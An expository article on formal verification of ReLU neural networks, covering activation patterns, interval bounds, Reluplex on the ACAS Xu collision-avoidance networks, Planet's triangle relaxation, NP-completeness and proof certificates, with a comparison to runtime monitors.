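# Formal verification of piecewise-linear neural networks and its relation to runtime monitoring

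## What is proved about a network and what a monitor checks

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically what a trained network will output for every input in a stated set. The idea comes from program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) describes an early method that worked on networks of 6 nodes and another for which 26 nodes were already a challenge. His tool Planet and Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, also published in 2017, handled much larger networks by supporting only units whose output is a piecewise-linear function of their input. Most later verifiers have the same restriction.

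A runtime monitor runs alongside a network in operation and either accepts each input or raises a warning, without proving anything about the network itself. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed such a monitor and contrasted it with the verifiers Reluplex and Planet. How much can be guaranteed by either approach depends on how piecewise-linear networks compute, and a network with two inputs is enough to show most of how they do so.

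### Networks made of linear pieces

In a feedforward network, values pass from input to output layer by layer, with no loops. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a simple function to the result, c. For a ReLU (rectified linear unit), that function is max(0, c). A ReLU has two phases. When c is positive it is active and outputs c, and when c is negative it is inactive and outputs 0. At c = 0 both phases give the same output, so the unit can be labelled either way.

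Image networks often also contain max-pooling units, which output their largest input. A max-pooling unit's phase is given by which input is largest. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q, so ReLUs can reproduce max-pooling exactly.

The running example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1:

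- a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2
- h1 = max(0, a) and h2 = max(0, b)
- y = h1 + h2

The input (0.5, 0.2) gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, so both ReLUs are active and y = 1. The list of phases that an input produces is its activation pattern. While both ReLUs stay active, y equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which is just 2·x1. The other patterns give other formulas, and the two diagonals of the input square separate them:

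| h1 | h2 | Part of the square | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right triangle, x1 > \|x2\| | 2·x1 |
| active | inactive | top triangle, x2 > \|x1\| | x1 + x2 |
| inactive | active | bottom triangle, x2 < −\|x1\| | x1 − x2 |
| inactive | inactive | left triangle, x1 < −\|x2\| | 0 |

Neighbouring formulas agree along the diagonals, so y is continuous. Its minimum is 0, which it takes throughout the left triangle, and its maximum is 2, which it reaches along the right edge, where x1 = 1. The output range, the smallest interval containing every value of y on the square, is therefore [0, 2].

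The same thing happens at any size. Choose a phase for every ReLU. In the first layer each weighted sum is linear in the inputs, so "this ReLU is active" is a linear inequality, and once the phases are settled the layer's outputs are linear in the inputs too. That makes the second layer's sums linear, and so on to the end. What remains is one linear function (strictly an affine one, since the biases add constants) on a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write this out with matrices. For one hidden layer and a linear output,

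f(x) = W2·D·(W1·x + b1) + b2,

where W1 and W2 hold the weights, b1 and b2 the biases, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. In the running network W1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W2 is (1, 1) and the biases are zero. Setting the diagonal of D to (1, 0) gives the coefficients (1, 1), which is the x1 + x2 of the top triangle.

With n ReLUs there are at most 2^n patterns, though some may match no input. Huchette and colleagues give an example with three ReLUs over two inputs that has seven regions instead of eight, since three lines cut a plane into at most seven parts. Real networks can have far fewer regions than the maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices through the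 input space. The count was roughly half the square of the number of ReLUs and changed little over training. For three layers of 20 ReLUs, that is about 1,800 regions on a slice, compared with 2^60 (around 10^18) conceivable patterns.

Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average count is useful for a controller with a few inputs. It is less useful for images, because the number of inputs appears as an exponent, and even a small MNIST image has 784 pixels. For networks with no more ReLUs than inputs, the bound is 2^n again.

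In principle, anyone can find an output range by solving a linear program for each pattern, which means maximising a linear expression under linear inequalities. The running example has four patterns, but a network with 300 ReLUs may have 2^300. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### Bounds from interval arithmetic

A much cheaper method gives up on exactness. Interval arithmetic replaces each number by a lower and an upper bound and pushes the bounds through the network. To add two intervals, add the lower ends and add the upper ends. To subtract, take the lower end of the first minus the upper end of the second, and the reverse for the top. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it can act on the two ends separately. On the running network:

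1. a = x1 + x2 lies in [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2].
2. b = x1 − x2 lies in [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2].
3. h1 and h2 each lie in [max(0, −2), max(0, 2)] = [0, 2].
4. y = h1 + h2 lies in [0 + 0, 2 + 2] = [0, 4].

No step excludes a value that can occur, so [0, 4] contains the whole output range. It is an over-approximation, twice as wide as the true range. For y to reach 4, a and b would both have to equal 2, but a equals 2 only at the input (1, 1) and b only at (1, −1), so no single input gives both.

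The first three steps are exact. All the error comes from the last addition, which treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently, although both depend on x1 and x2. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses the usual name for this, the dependency problem, and notes that chained computations amplify it, which particularly affects deep networks.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced ReluVal, a verifier that tightens interval bounds in two ways. One is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers for as long as possible. In their example, a toy steering network takes an intruder's distance u, between 4 and 6, and its angle v, between 1 and 5. Two hidden ReLUs receive 2u + 3v and u + v, and the output, the steering angle, is their difference. Plain intervals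 put the steering angle in [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that it stays below 20. Subtracting the formulas instead gives u + 2v, whose range of [6, 16] proves that the angle stays below 20.

This works so well because both ReLUs in the example are active over the entire region. In the running network, a and b can each be positive or negative, so their linear formulas cannot pass through the ReLUs unchanged. ReluVal replaces the formulas with numeric bounds, and the result is again [0, 4].

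The other remedy is to cut the input region into pieces and bound each separately. Take the half of the square with x2 between 0 and 1. Now a lies in [−1, 2] and b in [−2, 1], so y lies in [0, 3], and the lower half gives the same interval by symmetry. Four strips bring the upper bound down to 2.5. In general, strips of width w give 2 + w, so cuts of this kind can prove any bound above 2 and creep towards 2 itself without reaching it. With two inputs the cuts are cheap. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would produce 2^784 boxes, and Wang and colleagues accordingly cut first along the input that influences the output most. (Planet goes another way and encloses each undecided ReLU in a triangle of linear constraints, which preserves part of the link between its input and its output.)

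### The verification problem and the output-range problem

Liu and colleagues state the verification problem as an implication. Given a network that computes f, an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs, decide whether

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

The implication is the property to be proved. On the running network, with the square as X, the property y ≤ 2.5 is true, but y ≤ 1.5 is false because the counterexample (1, 0) gives y = 2.

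Ehlers poses the problem as a search for an input that, together with its output, satisfies a given set of linear constraints, or for a proof that none exists. To prove that y stays below 2.5, one adds the constraint y ≥ 2.5 to the bounds on x1 and x2 and shows that no input satisfies them all. *Fast and Complete* (2020) instead merges the property into the last layer, so the verifier only has to check whether a single output is ever negative. For y ≤ 2.5, that output would be 2.5 − h1 − h2. These formulations all describe the same problem, but the search version explains why verifiers look so much like constraint solvers.

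The output-range problem asks for numbers where the verification problem asks for a verdict. Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, define it for a network, a bounded polyhedron P of inputs and a tolerance δ > 0. The answer has to be an interval [l, u] that contains f(x) for every x in P and overshoots by at most δ at either end:

u − δ ≤ max f(x) and l + δ ≥ min f(x), with x ranging over P.

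With δ = 0.1, the interval [−0.05, 2.08] is a correct answer for the running network, but the interval [0, 4] from interval arithmetic is not.

A procedure for either problem yields one for the other, up to the tolerance. Suppose a range tool returns u = 2.08 with δ = 0.1. Then y ≤ 2.5 is true, since 2.08 is below 2.5. The property y ≤ 1.9 is false, since the maximum must be at least 1.98. For y ≤ 2 the answer is not fine enough, and the tool has to run again with a smaller δ. (If the threshold coincides exactly with the maximum, as it does here, shrinking δ may never settle the matter.)

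Conversely, yes/no queries can find the range by bisection. Interval arithmetic shows that the maximum of y is between 0 and 4. The first query is whether y ≤ 2 always holds. The verifier proves that it does, so the upper bound drops to 2. The second query is whether y ≤ 1 always holds. The verifier returns a counterexample, say (0.75, 0.25), where y = 1.5, so the lower bound rises to 1.5. Each query at least halves the gap between the bounds, so six queries are always enough to reduce it from 4 to below 0.1.

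Many properties that people want to prove concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input should not change the network's decision. For a classifier, which outputs one score per class and picks the highest, Liu and colleagues take X to be all inputs within a distance ε of some reference input x0, and Y to be all score lists in which the correct class scores higher than every other class. If distance means the largest change to any single component of the input, X is a box.

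We can turn the network in our running example into a classifier by adding a second output with the constant value 1 and having the network answer "high" when y is larger. At the reference input (0.8, 0), y is 1.6, so the answer is "high". With ε = 0.2, x1 lies in [0.6, 1] and x2 in [−0.2, 0.2]. Both ReLUs stay active throughout this box, so y = 2·x1 is at least 1.2 and the robustness claim is true. Plain interval arithmetic can't prove the claim because it only bounds y by [0.8, 2.4], which includes values below 1. Carrying formulas through the network does prove it, because this preserves the relation y = 2·x1.

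A robustness claim covers only the inputs near one reference input, so each image needs its own proof. Wang and colleagues attempted proofs for 5,000 randomly selected MNIST test images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 5 units, and succeeded for 39.4% of them.

Controller limits are easier to write down. If y is a throttle command and the hardware tolerates at most 2.5, the property is y ≤ 2.5 for every state in which the controller will operate. Dutta and colleagues mention similar cases, such as commands that lock a robotic arm or push a throttle past its rated limits. Some limits apply only under a condition. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses the example of a robot that must not move right when there is an obstacle to its right. The input region is then the set of states with an obstacle on that side, which is easy to describe if the inputs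 are positions and very hard if they are camera pixels.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. For the property y ≤ 2.5 on the running network, it computes the range [0, 4] for y and can only return "unknown", although the property is true. Solving an exact linear program for each of the four activation patterns is sound and complete.

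Liu and colleagues treat a mistaken report of a violation as a failure of completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts it against soundness. The difference matters little, because anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it. A mistaken "proved" is much harder to catch, and it can let a dangerous network into service. Even a sound verifier's guarantee concerns an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the difference between that network and the deployed one to mislead verifiers that count as sound.

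### What a runtime monitor checks

Both approaches respond to the limits of testing. A test set contains only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs in a region. On the running network, the property y ≤ 1.95 fails only on a sliver along the right edge that makes up about 1.3% of the square. A hundred random tests will miss the sliver more than a quarter of the time, while a complete verifier cannot miss it. In networks with hundreds of inputs, the failing fraction may be far smaller.

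But a proof needs someone to write down X and Y first, and for many perception tasks nobody knows how. Ehlers gives the example of telling a handwritten 2 from a 7, where formalising the difference for all common handwriting is so difficult that people train a network instead. Robustness around known images is a partial substitute, but it leaves out every image that resembles none of them. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, observe that in complex autonomous systems even the set of situations the system is supposed to handle is often only implicit in the data that engineers happened to collect.

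During operation, a monitor can check an output against y ≤ 2.5 with one comparison, but checking whether the object ahead is a pedestrian would require the correct answer, which the car relies on the network to provide. The check therefore has to be indirect. Cheng and colleagues mention comparing the output with a second sensor, checking it against physical laws, checking its consistency from one video frame to the next, and inspecting the network's internal values.

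A network's confidence is not a reliable sign that an input resembles its training data. In the same tutorial, networks trained on the MNIST digits were given 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures received a digit label with a probability of 0.95 or more.

The monitor that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed in 2018 uses a record, made after training, of which ReLUs in a chosen layer are active when the training data are run through the network again. Other designs record the smallest and largest value of each unit. In operation, the monitor compares the layer's behavior on each new input with this record and warns if it finds nothing similar. A warning means that the training data offer no support for the network's decision, though the decision may still be correct.

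Suppose that all the training inputs of the example network came from the right triangle, so that the record holds a single pattern, with both ReLUs active. The input (−0.5, 0.8) gives a = 0.3 and b = −1.3, so the second ReLU is inactive and the monitor warns. The output is 0.3, which is within the bound y ≤ 2.5 proved for the whole square. If 0.3 is the right answer and the network was meant to handle such inputs, the warning is a false alarm. The input (0.9, 0) produces the recorded pattern and the output 1.8, and the monitor accepts it even if the right answer is 0.5. If a faulty sensor delivers (3, 0), the output is 6, and the proof does not apply because it covers only inputs in the square.

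A proof covers every input in a region specified beforehand, while a monitor checks each input as it arrives, usually by its similarity to training data. The 2018 monitoring paper objects that Reluplex and Planet need a domain expert to supply the property and can handle only piecewise-linear networks with few neurons, whereas its own monitor works on networks of any size as long as the monitored units are ReLUs. The objection about size is dated, since it describes the tools of 2017, but verifiers still need someone to supply the property. Dutta and colleagues object that monitoring can add significant overhead and may leave no room for graceful recovery. They are writing about controllers whose outputs exceed a limit, where a design-time proof is available and plainly better, since engineers can retrain a network that fails it. A monitor gives its warning while the machine is moving, and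 at ten frames a second, which Cheng and colleagues call a realistic rate for a driving system, a car at 108 km/h travels three metres between frames.

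## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, belongs to the family meant to succeed TCAS, the warning system required on all large commercial aircraft. Its developers had focused on a lookup table that lists the best advice for each situation, but the table needs more than 2 GB, a lot for certified avionics hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their verifier on an early prototype, a set of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

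Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

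Earlier certification work for aircraft collision-avoidance systems relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated. A proof can rule out such advice, but the verifiers available before Reluplex could not handle collision-avoidance networks of this size.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. Katz and colleagues, like Ehlers, include a violation of the property among the constraints, so any solution is a counterexample.

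Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method keeps a list of linear equations and, for each variable, a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. The current values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and the algorithm moves these inside one by one. It can directly change only the variables on the right-hand side of the equations (an "update"), because their values determine those on the left. To change a variable on the left, it first rearranges an equation so that this variable trades places with one on the right (a "pivot"). If a variable on the left is out of bounds and no variable on the right of its equation can move it back without violating its own bounds, the constraints have no solution.

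ReLUs don't fit into this scheme because they aren't linear. Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, one for the sum it receives and one for the value it outputs. In the running example, these pairs are a with h1 and b with h2. The simplex method treats the two variables as unrelated. Reluplex checks separately whether they satisfy the ReLU function, and allows temporary violations, just as simplex allows variables to be temporarily outside their bounds.

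Suppose we want to know whether y can be at least 1.5 on the input square. The equations are

a = x1 + x2, b = x1 − x2, y = h1 + h2,

with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 at least 0, and y at least 1.5. Every variable starts at 0. (Katz and colleagues add an auxiliary variable to each equation, which makes no difference here.)

1. The value of y is too low. Reluplex pivots y with h1, which gives h1 = y − h2, and updates y to 1.5. This makes h1 equal to 1.5 as well.
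2. All the bounds now hold, but the first pair disagrees: a is 0, so h1 ought to be 0, and it is 1.5. Reluplex repairs the pair by raising a to 1.5. Since a is on the left, it first pivots a with x2, which gives x2 = a − x1. The update then pushes x2 up to 1.5.
3. The largest value allowed for x2 is 1. Reluplex pivots x2 with x1, which gives x1 = a − x2, and lowers x2 to 1. This raises x1 to 0.5.

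| | x1 | x2 | a | h1 | b | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| After step 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the last row, every bound holds and both ReLU pairs are consistent, so the input (0.5, 1) satisfies the query. The solver found this input without having to guess whether any ReLU was active or inactive.

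A different pivot in step 2 would have made the search harder. If a trades places with x1, the search arrives at the input (1, 0.5), where b is 0.5 but h2 is still 0. Raising h2 to 0.5 lowers h1 to 1, because their sum must stay at 1.5, so the first pair disagrees again. To avoid repeating such repairs indefinitely, Reluplex counts how often it has repaired each pair. When a pair's count reaches five (a number that worked well in experiments), it splits the query in two. For the first pair, one version has a ≥ 0 and the other has a ≤ 0, and the ReLU is linear in each. In the worst case Reluplex splits every ReLU and solves a separate linear program for each activation pattern, so in exact arithmetic the method is sound and complete.

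Tighter bounds often make splitting unnecessary. For example, to prove that y ≤ 2.5, Reluplex searches for an input with y ≥ 2.5. Interval arithmetic shows that h2 is at most 2. Since h1 = y − h2, h1 is at least 0.5, and a ReLU with a positive output must be active. By the same argument, the other ReLU is also active. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so no such input exists and the property is proved without splitting. Interval arithmetic alone only gave y ≤ 4 because it works forwards from the inputs without using the requirement on y. Using it, the argument proves any bound above 2.

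On the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the phases of all the others. Reluplex also tracks which split led to a contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it abandons the last three at once instead of trying their alternatives.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues specified ten properties that the networks should have. The times below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

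| | Situation | Claim | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 17 km away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Holds on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds on 1 network, fails on 35 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Holds on all 42 | 7.8 |
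| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away but slower | Never "clear of conflict" | Holds on all 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Holds (1 network) | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 3.7 km away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds (1 network) | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timeout (1 network) | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails (1 network) | 11.1 |
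| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Holds (1 network) | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 11 km away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds (1 network) | 5.5 |

Reluplex answered 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computing, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. For property 1, it needed an average of 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network. That is slow, but the number of splits is far smaller than the 2^300 conceivable activation patterns.

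The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may go on doing so even when the intruder is far away, and the property needed correcting to reflect this. Checking property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. Proving all ten properties would not establish that the aircraft will not collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft move once they follow the advice. Katz and colleagues left this question to future work.

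They also tested robustness on one of the networks, using five arbitrary reference inputs and five values of δ, the largest change allowed to any input. Three of the reference inputs were robust even at δ = 0.1, the largest value. For another, Reluplex found inputs that changed the advice at 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that there were none at 0.025 and 0.01. Proofs take much longer as δ grows. For the slowest reference input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1. A stronger kind of robustness, which covers all inputs at once instead of those near a single reference input, requires two copies of the network side by side, and Katz and colleagues could only prove it for small networks.

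"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests whether a special-purpose solver was worth building by running eight simple queries on two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours each. Of the general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, answered three within about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it failed whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

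All eight queries had solutions, so this comparison measures how fast the solvers find a solution, not how fast they prove that none exists. I would draw only limited conclusions from it.

The encoding may also have hurt Gurobi's performance. It gives each ReLU a 0/1 variable for its phase and uses a very large constant to switch off the constraints of the other phase. The larger that constant, the fewer possibilities the constraints rule out before the solver starts to split cases.

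### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. In verification, the answer is "yes" when a violating input exists. Katz and colleagues show that verification is at least as hard as the rest of NP by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all such formulas.

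Each variable of the formula becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three terms are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The flat part of the ReLU stops a clause with three true terms from making up for a clause with none. The network adds up the results, and the query is whether some input makes the sum equal the number of clauses. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every formula quickly.

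Because inputs can be fractions, setting p, q and r to 1/3 each would satisfy "p or q or r" without making any of them true. To exclude fractions, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x, with a small ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As written, this condition still lets fractions through. With ε = 0.1, for example, the input 0.5 gives 0, which passes. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes this, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

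Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof, though they saw no reason to doubt the theorem. One flaw concerns the certificate. The original proof uses the violating input but never shows that it has a polynomial number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the phases of the ReLUs instead. Once the phases are known, a linear program finds the input in polynomial time, and standard results limit its number of digits. Because the hard part is choosing the phases, verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

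According to Sälzer and Lange, verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even for networks whose weights and biases are restricted to zero, one positive value and one negative value. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that for one hidden layer and one output, proving that the output never exceeds a given threshold is hard on any input region with an interior, such as a box. The property y ≤ 2.5 on the running example network has this form and is easy to verify only because the network is tiny. Networks with a single input are easier to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that each linear piece of such a network covers an interval, and that two choices per hidden layer are enough to identify the piece. For a fixed number of layers, there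 are therefore only polynomially many pieces to check.

These theorems are about the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas, and the theorems can't be used to predict how long it will take to verify a trained network with 300 ReLUs. Even networks that encode formulas can be manageable at moderate sizes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using a construction inspired by the one in the Reluplex paper. Four of the thirteen competing tools solved all 100. Another set of test networks in the competition came from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose phase is undecided, which makes the property harder to prove. The difficulty of a proof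 therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

### Marabou and proof certificates

Reluplex was a proof of concept. Its successor, Marabou, began as a re-implementation from scratch with its own linear-programming engine, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes its later development. One addition addresses a weakness that Katz and colleagues had acknowledged in Reluplex. A counterexample is easy to check, but the answer "no violation exists" may rest on millions of floating-point pivots, and their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. They suggested having the solver produce proofs that a separate program could check.

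*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) does this for Marabou. The certificate is a tree that reproduces the solver's splits. At the end of each branch is a list of multipliers, known as a Farkas vector, that combines the linear equations into an obvious contradiction. Take the query y ≥ 2.5 on the running network, in the branch where both ReLUs are active. The equations are

y − h1 − h2 = 0, h1 − x1 − x2 = 0, h2 − x1 + x2 = 0.

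With the multipliers (1, 1, 1), the three equations add up to y − 2·x1 = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1, so y − 2·x1 is at least 0.5. The checker only has to add the equations and compare the result with the bounds, which is far simpler than searching for the multipliers. If the solver settled a phase by tightening a bound instead of splitting, the certificate needs a justification for that step too. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which is about shrinking certificates, treats such steps as lemmas with their own vectors. Certificate size is a concern because a search with 37,000 splits ends in about as many branches.

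In the 2022 paper's tests, the checker could not derive a contradiction at 77 branch ends, although Marabou's answers were correct. The certificates also leave out Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts, so an error there would go unnoticed. The checker itself may contain mistakes too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this last problem with a checker written in Imandra, a system for proving theorems about programs, and a proof in Imandra that the checker's core is sound.

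Most of the progress in speed since 2017 has come from other tools. The 2026 competition used the same ten aircraft properties but checked the first four on all 45 networks, making 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) answered every query, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The property holds in 139 queries and fails in 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 queries, not counting start-up time. Some of that gain is due to hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor. Marabou did not take part in the competition.

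Verifiers are faster now, but their answers still need certificates. On these same 186 queries, the organisers penalised three of the thirteen tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The competition does not yet require proofs that no violation exists, but Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

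## Planet: satisfiability search guided by a linear approximation

Planet, the verifier that Ehlers published in the same year as Reluplex, searches over phases, where a unit's phase is the linear piece it is on. Reluplex instead assigns values to the network's variables and repairs the ones that disagree. Planet chooses a phase for one unit at a time, looking for a combination under which some input violates the property. To keep this search short, Ehlers first adds linear constraints that cover the whole network. These constraints allow everything the network can do and somewhat more, so if they have no solution together with the negated property, no violation exists.

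### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU receives the sum c and outputs d = max(0, c), and c lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the phase is known and the unit is linear. Otherwise the graph of the ReLU has a flat piece from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising piece from (0, 0) to (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends. That line has slope u/(u − l), which gives the last of three constraints:

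d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

These constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Replacing an exact function with looser but simpler constraints is called relaxation, and this one is usually known as the triangle relaxation.

In the running network, a and b both lie in [−2, 2], so the sloping sides are h1 ≤ (a + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (b + 2)/2. Adding them gives

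y ≤ (a + b + 4)/2 = x1 + 2,

because a + b = 2·x1. The upper bound on y drops from the 4 of interval arithmetic to 3. The triangles improve on intervals because they keep a and b in the formula, where x2 cancels. They still miss the true maximum of 2. At the input (1, 0), for example, both ReLUs really output 1, but the triangles allow each of them to output 1.5.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) compares this with the linear constraints in Reluplex, which use d ≤ u in place of the sloping side. In the running example, those constraints leave the upper bound at 4.

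A narrower interval for c makes a thinner triangle, so it is important that the bounds l and u are tight. Interval arithmetic gives the initial bounds. A linear program can then tighten them by minimising and maximising each unit's sum under the constraints of the layers before it, and the resulting bounds are used to build the triangles of the next layer. This step does not improve the bounds for the network in the running example, because its first-layer bounds are already exact.

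### Max-pooling

For a max-pooling unit d = max(c1, …, ck), where each input ci has a lower bound li, Ehlers uses

d ≥ ci for every i, and d ≤ (c1 − l1) + … + (ck − lk) + max(l1, …, lk).

The upper bound is valid because, if cj is the largest input, the term cj − lj plus the final maximum is at least cj, and none of the other terms is negative.

This bound can be very loose. If four inputs range from 0 to 1 and all equal 0.5, the constraint allows an output of 2, whereas the plain interval bound is 1. The constraint is also looser than the triangle. If h1 is treated as the maximum of 0 and a, the constraint gives h1 ≤ a + 2, which is twice the triangle's upper bound.

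Planet's direct support for max-pooling was a practical advantage, because image networks often contain max-pooling units and the original Reluplex did not support them. These units can be rewritten as ReLUs, but a unit with 16 inputs then becomes 15 pairwise maxima, each with its own ReLU, which gives up to 2^15 combinations of phases. Planet treats it as one unit with 16 phases, one for each input that could be the largest.

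### Tightening the bounds with the negated property

Like Reluplex, Planet looks for a violation, so it can use the violation as an extra constraint when it computes bounds. Take the property that y stays below 2.5. The triangles alone prove only y ≤ 3. Now add y ≥ 2.5:

1. Since y ≤ x1 + 2, any violation has x1 ≥ 0.5.
2. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, both a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 are then at least −0.5.
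3. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the slope of the upper side is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The new triangles give h1 ≤ 0.8(a + 0.5) and h2 ≤ 0.8(b + 0.5).
4. Adding these gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

The contradiction proves the property without any case splits. A threshold closer to the true maximum takes more rounds. With the constraint y ≥ 2.1, the upper bound falls from 3 to 2.62, 2.32, 2.12 and then 2.01, which contradicts the constraint. Enough rounds will rule out any threshold above 2.

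Some properties can't be settled this way. Suppose the query is for an input in the square with y ≥ x1 + 1.6. No such input exists, because y − x1 equals the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which never exceeds 1 on the square. But the triangles imply only that y ≤ x1 + 2, and adding the query to them doesn't narrow the range of a or b, so Planet has to search.

### The search over phases

Planet chooses the phases with a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. For a ReLU, one Boolean variable records whether it is active. Each time the solver has chosen some phases, Planet checks whether a linear program has a solution before the search branches further. The linear program contains the input region, the weighted sums, the negated property, the exact linear formula of every unit whose phase the solver has chosen, and the relaxation of every other unit.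 If it has no solution, no choice of the remaining phases can produce a counterexample, so the solver abandons the branch.

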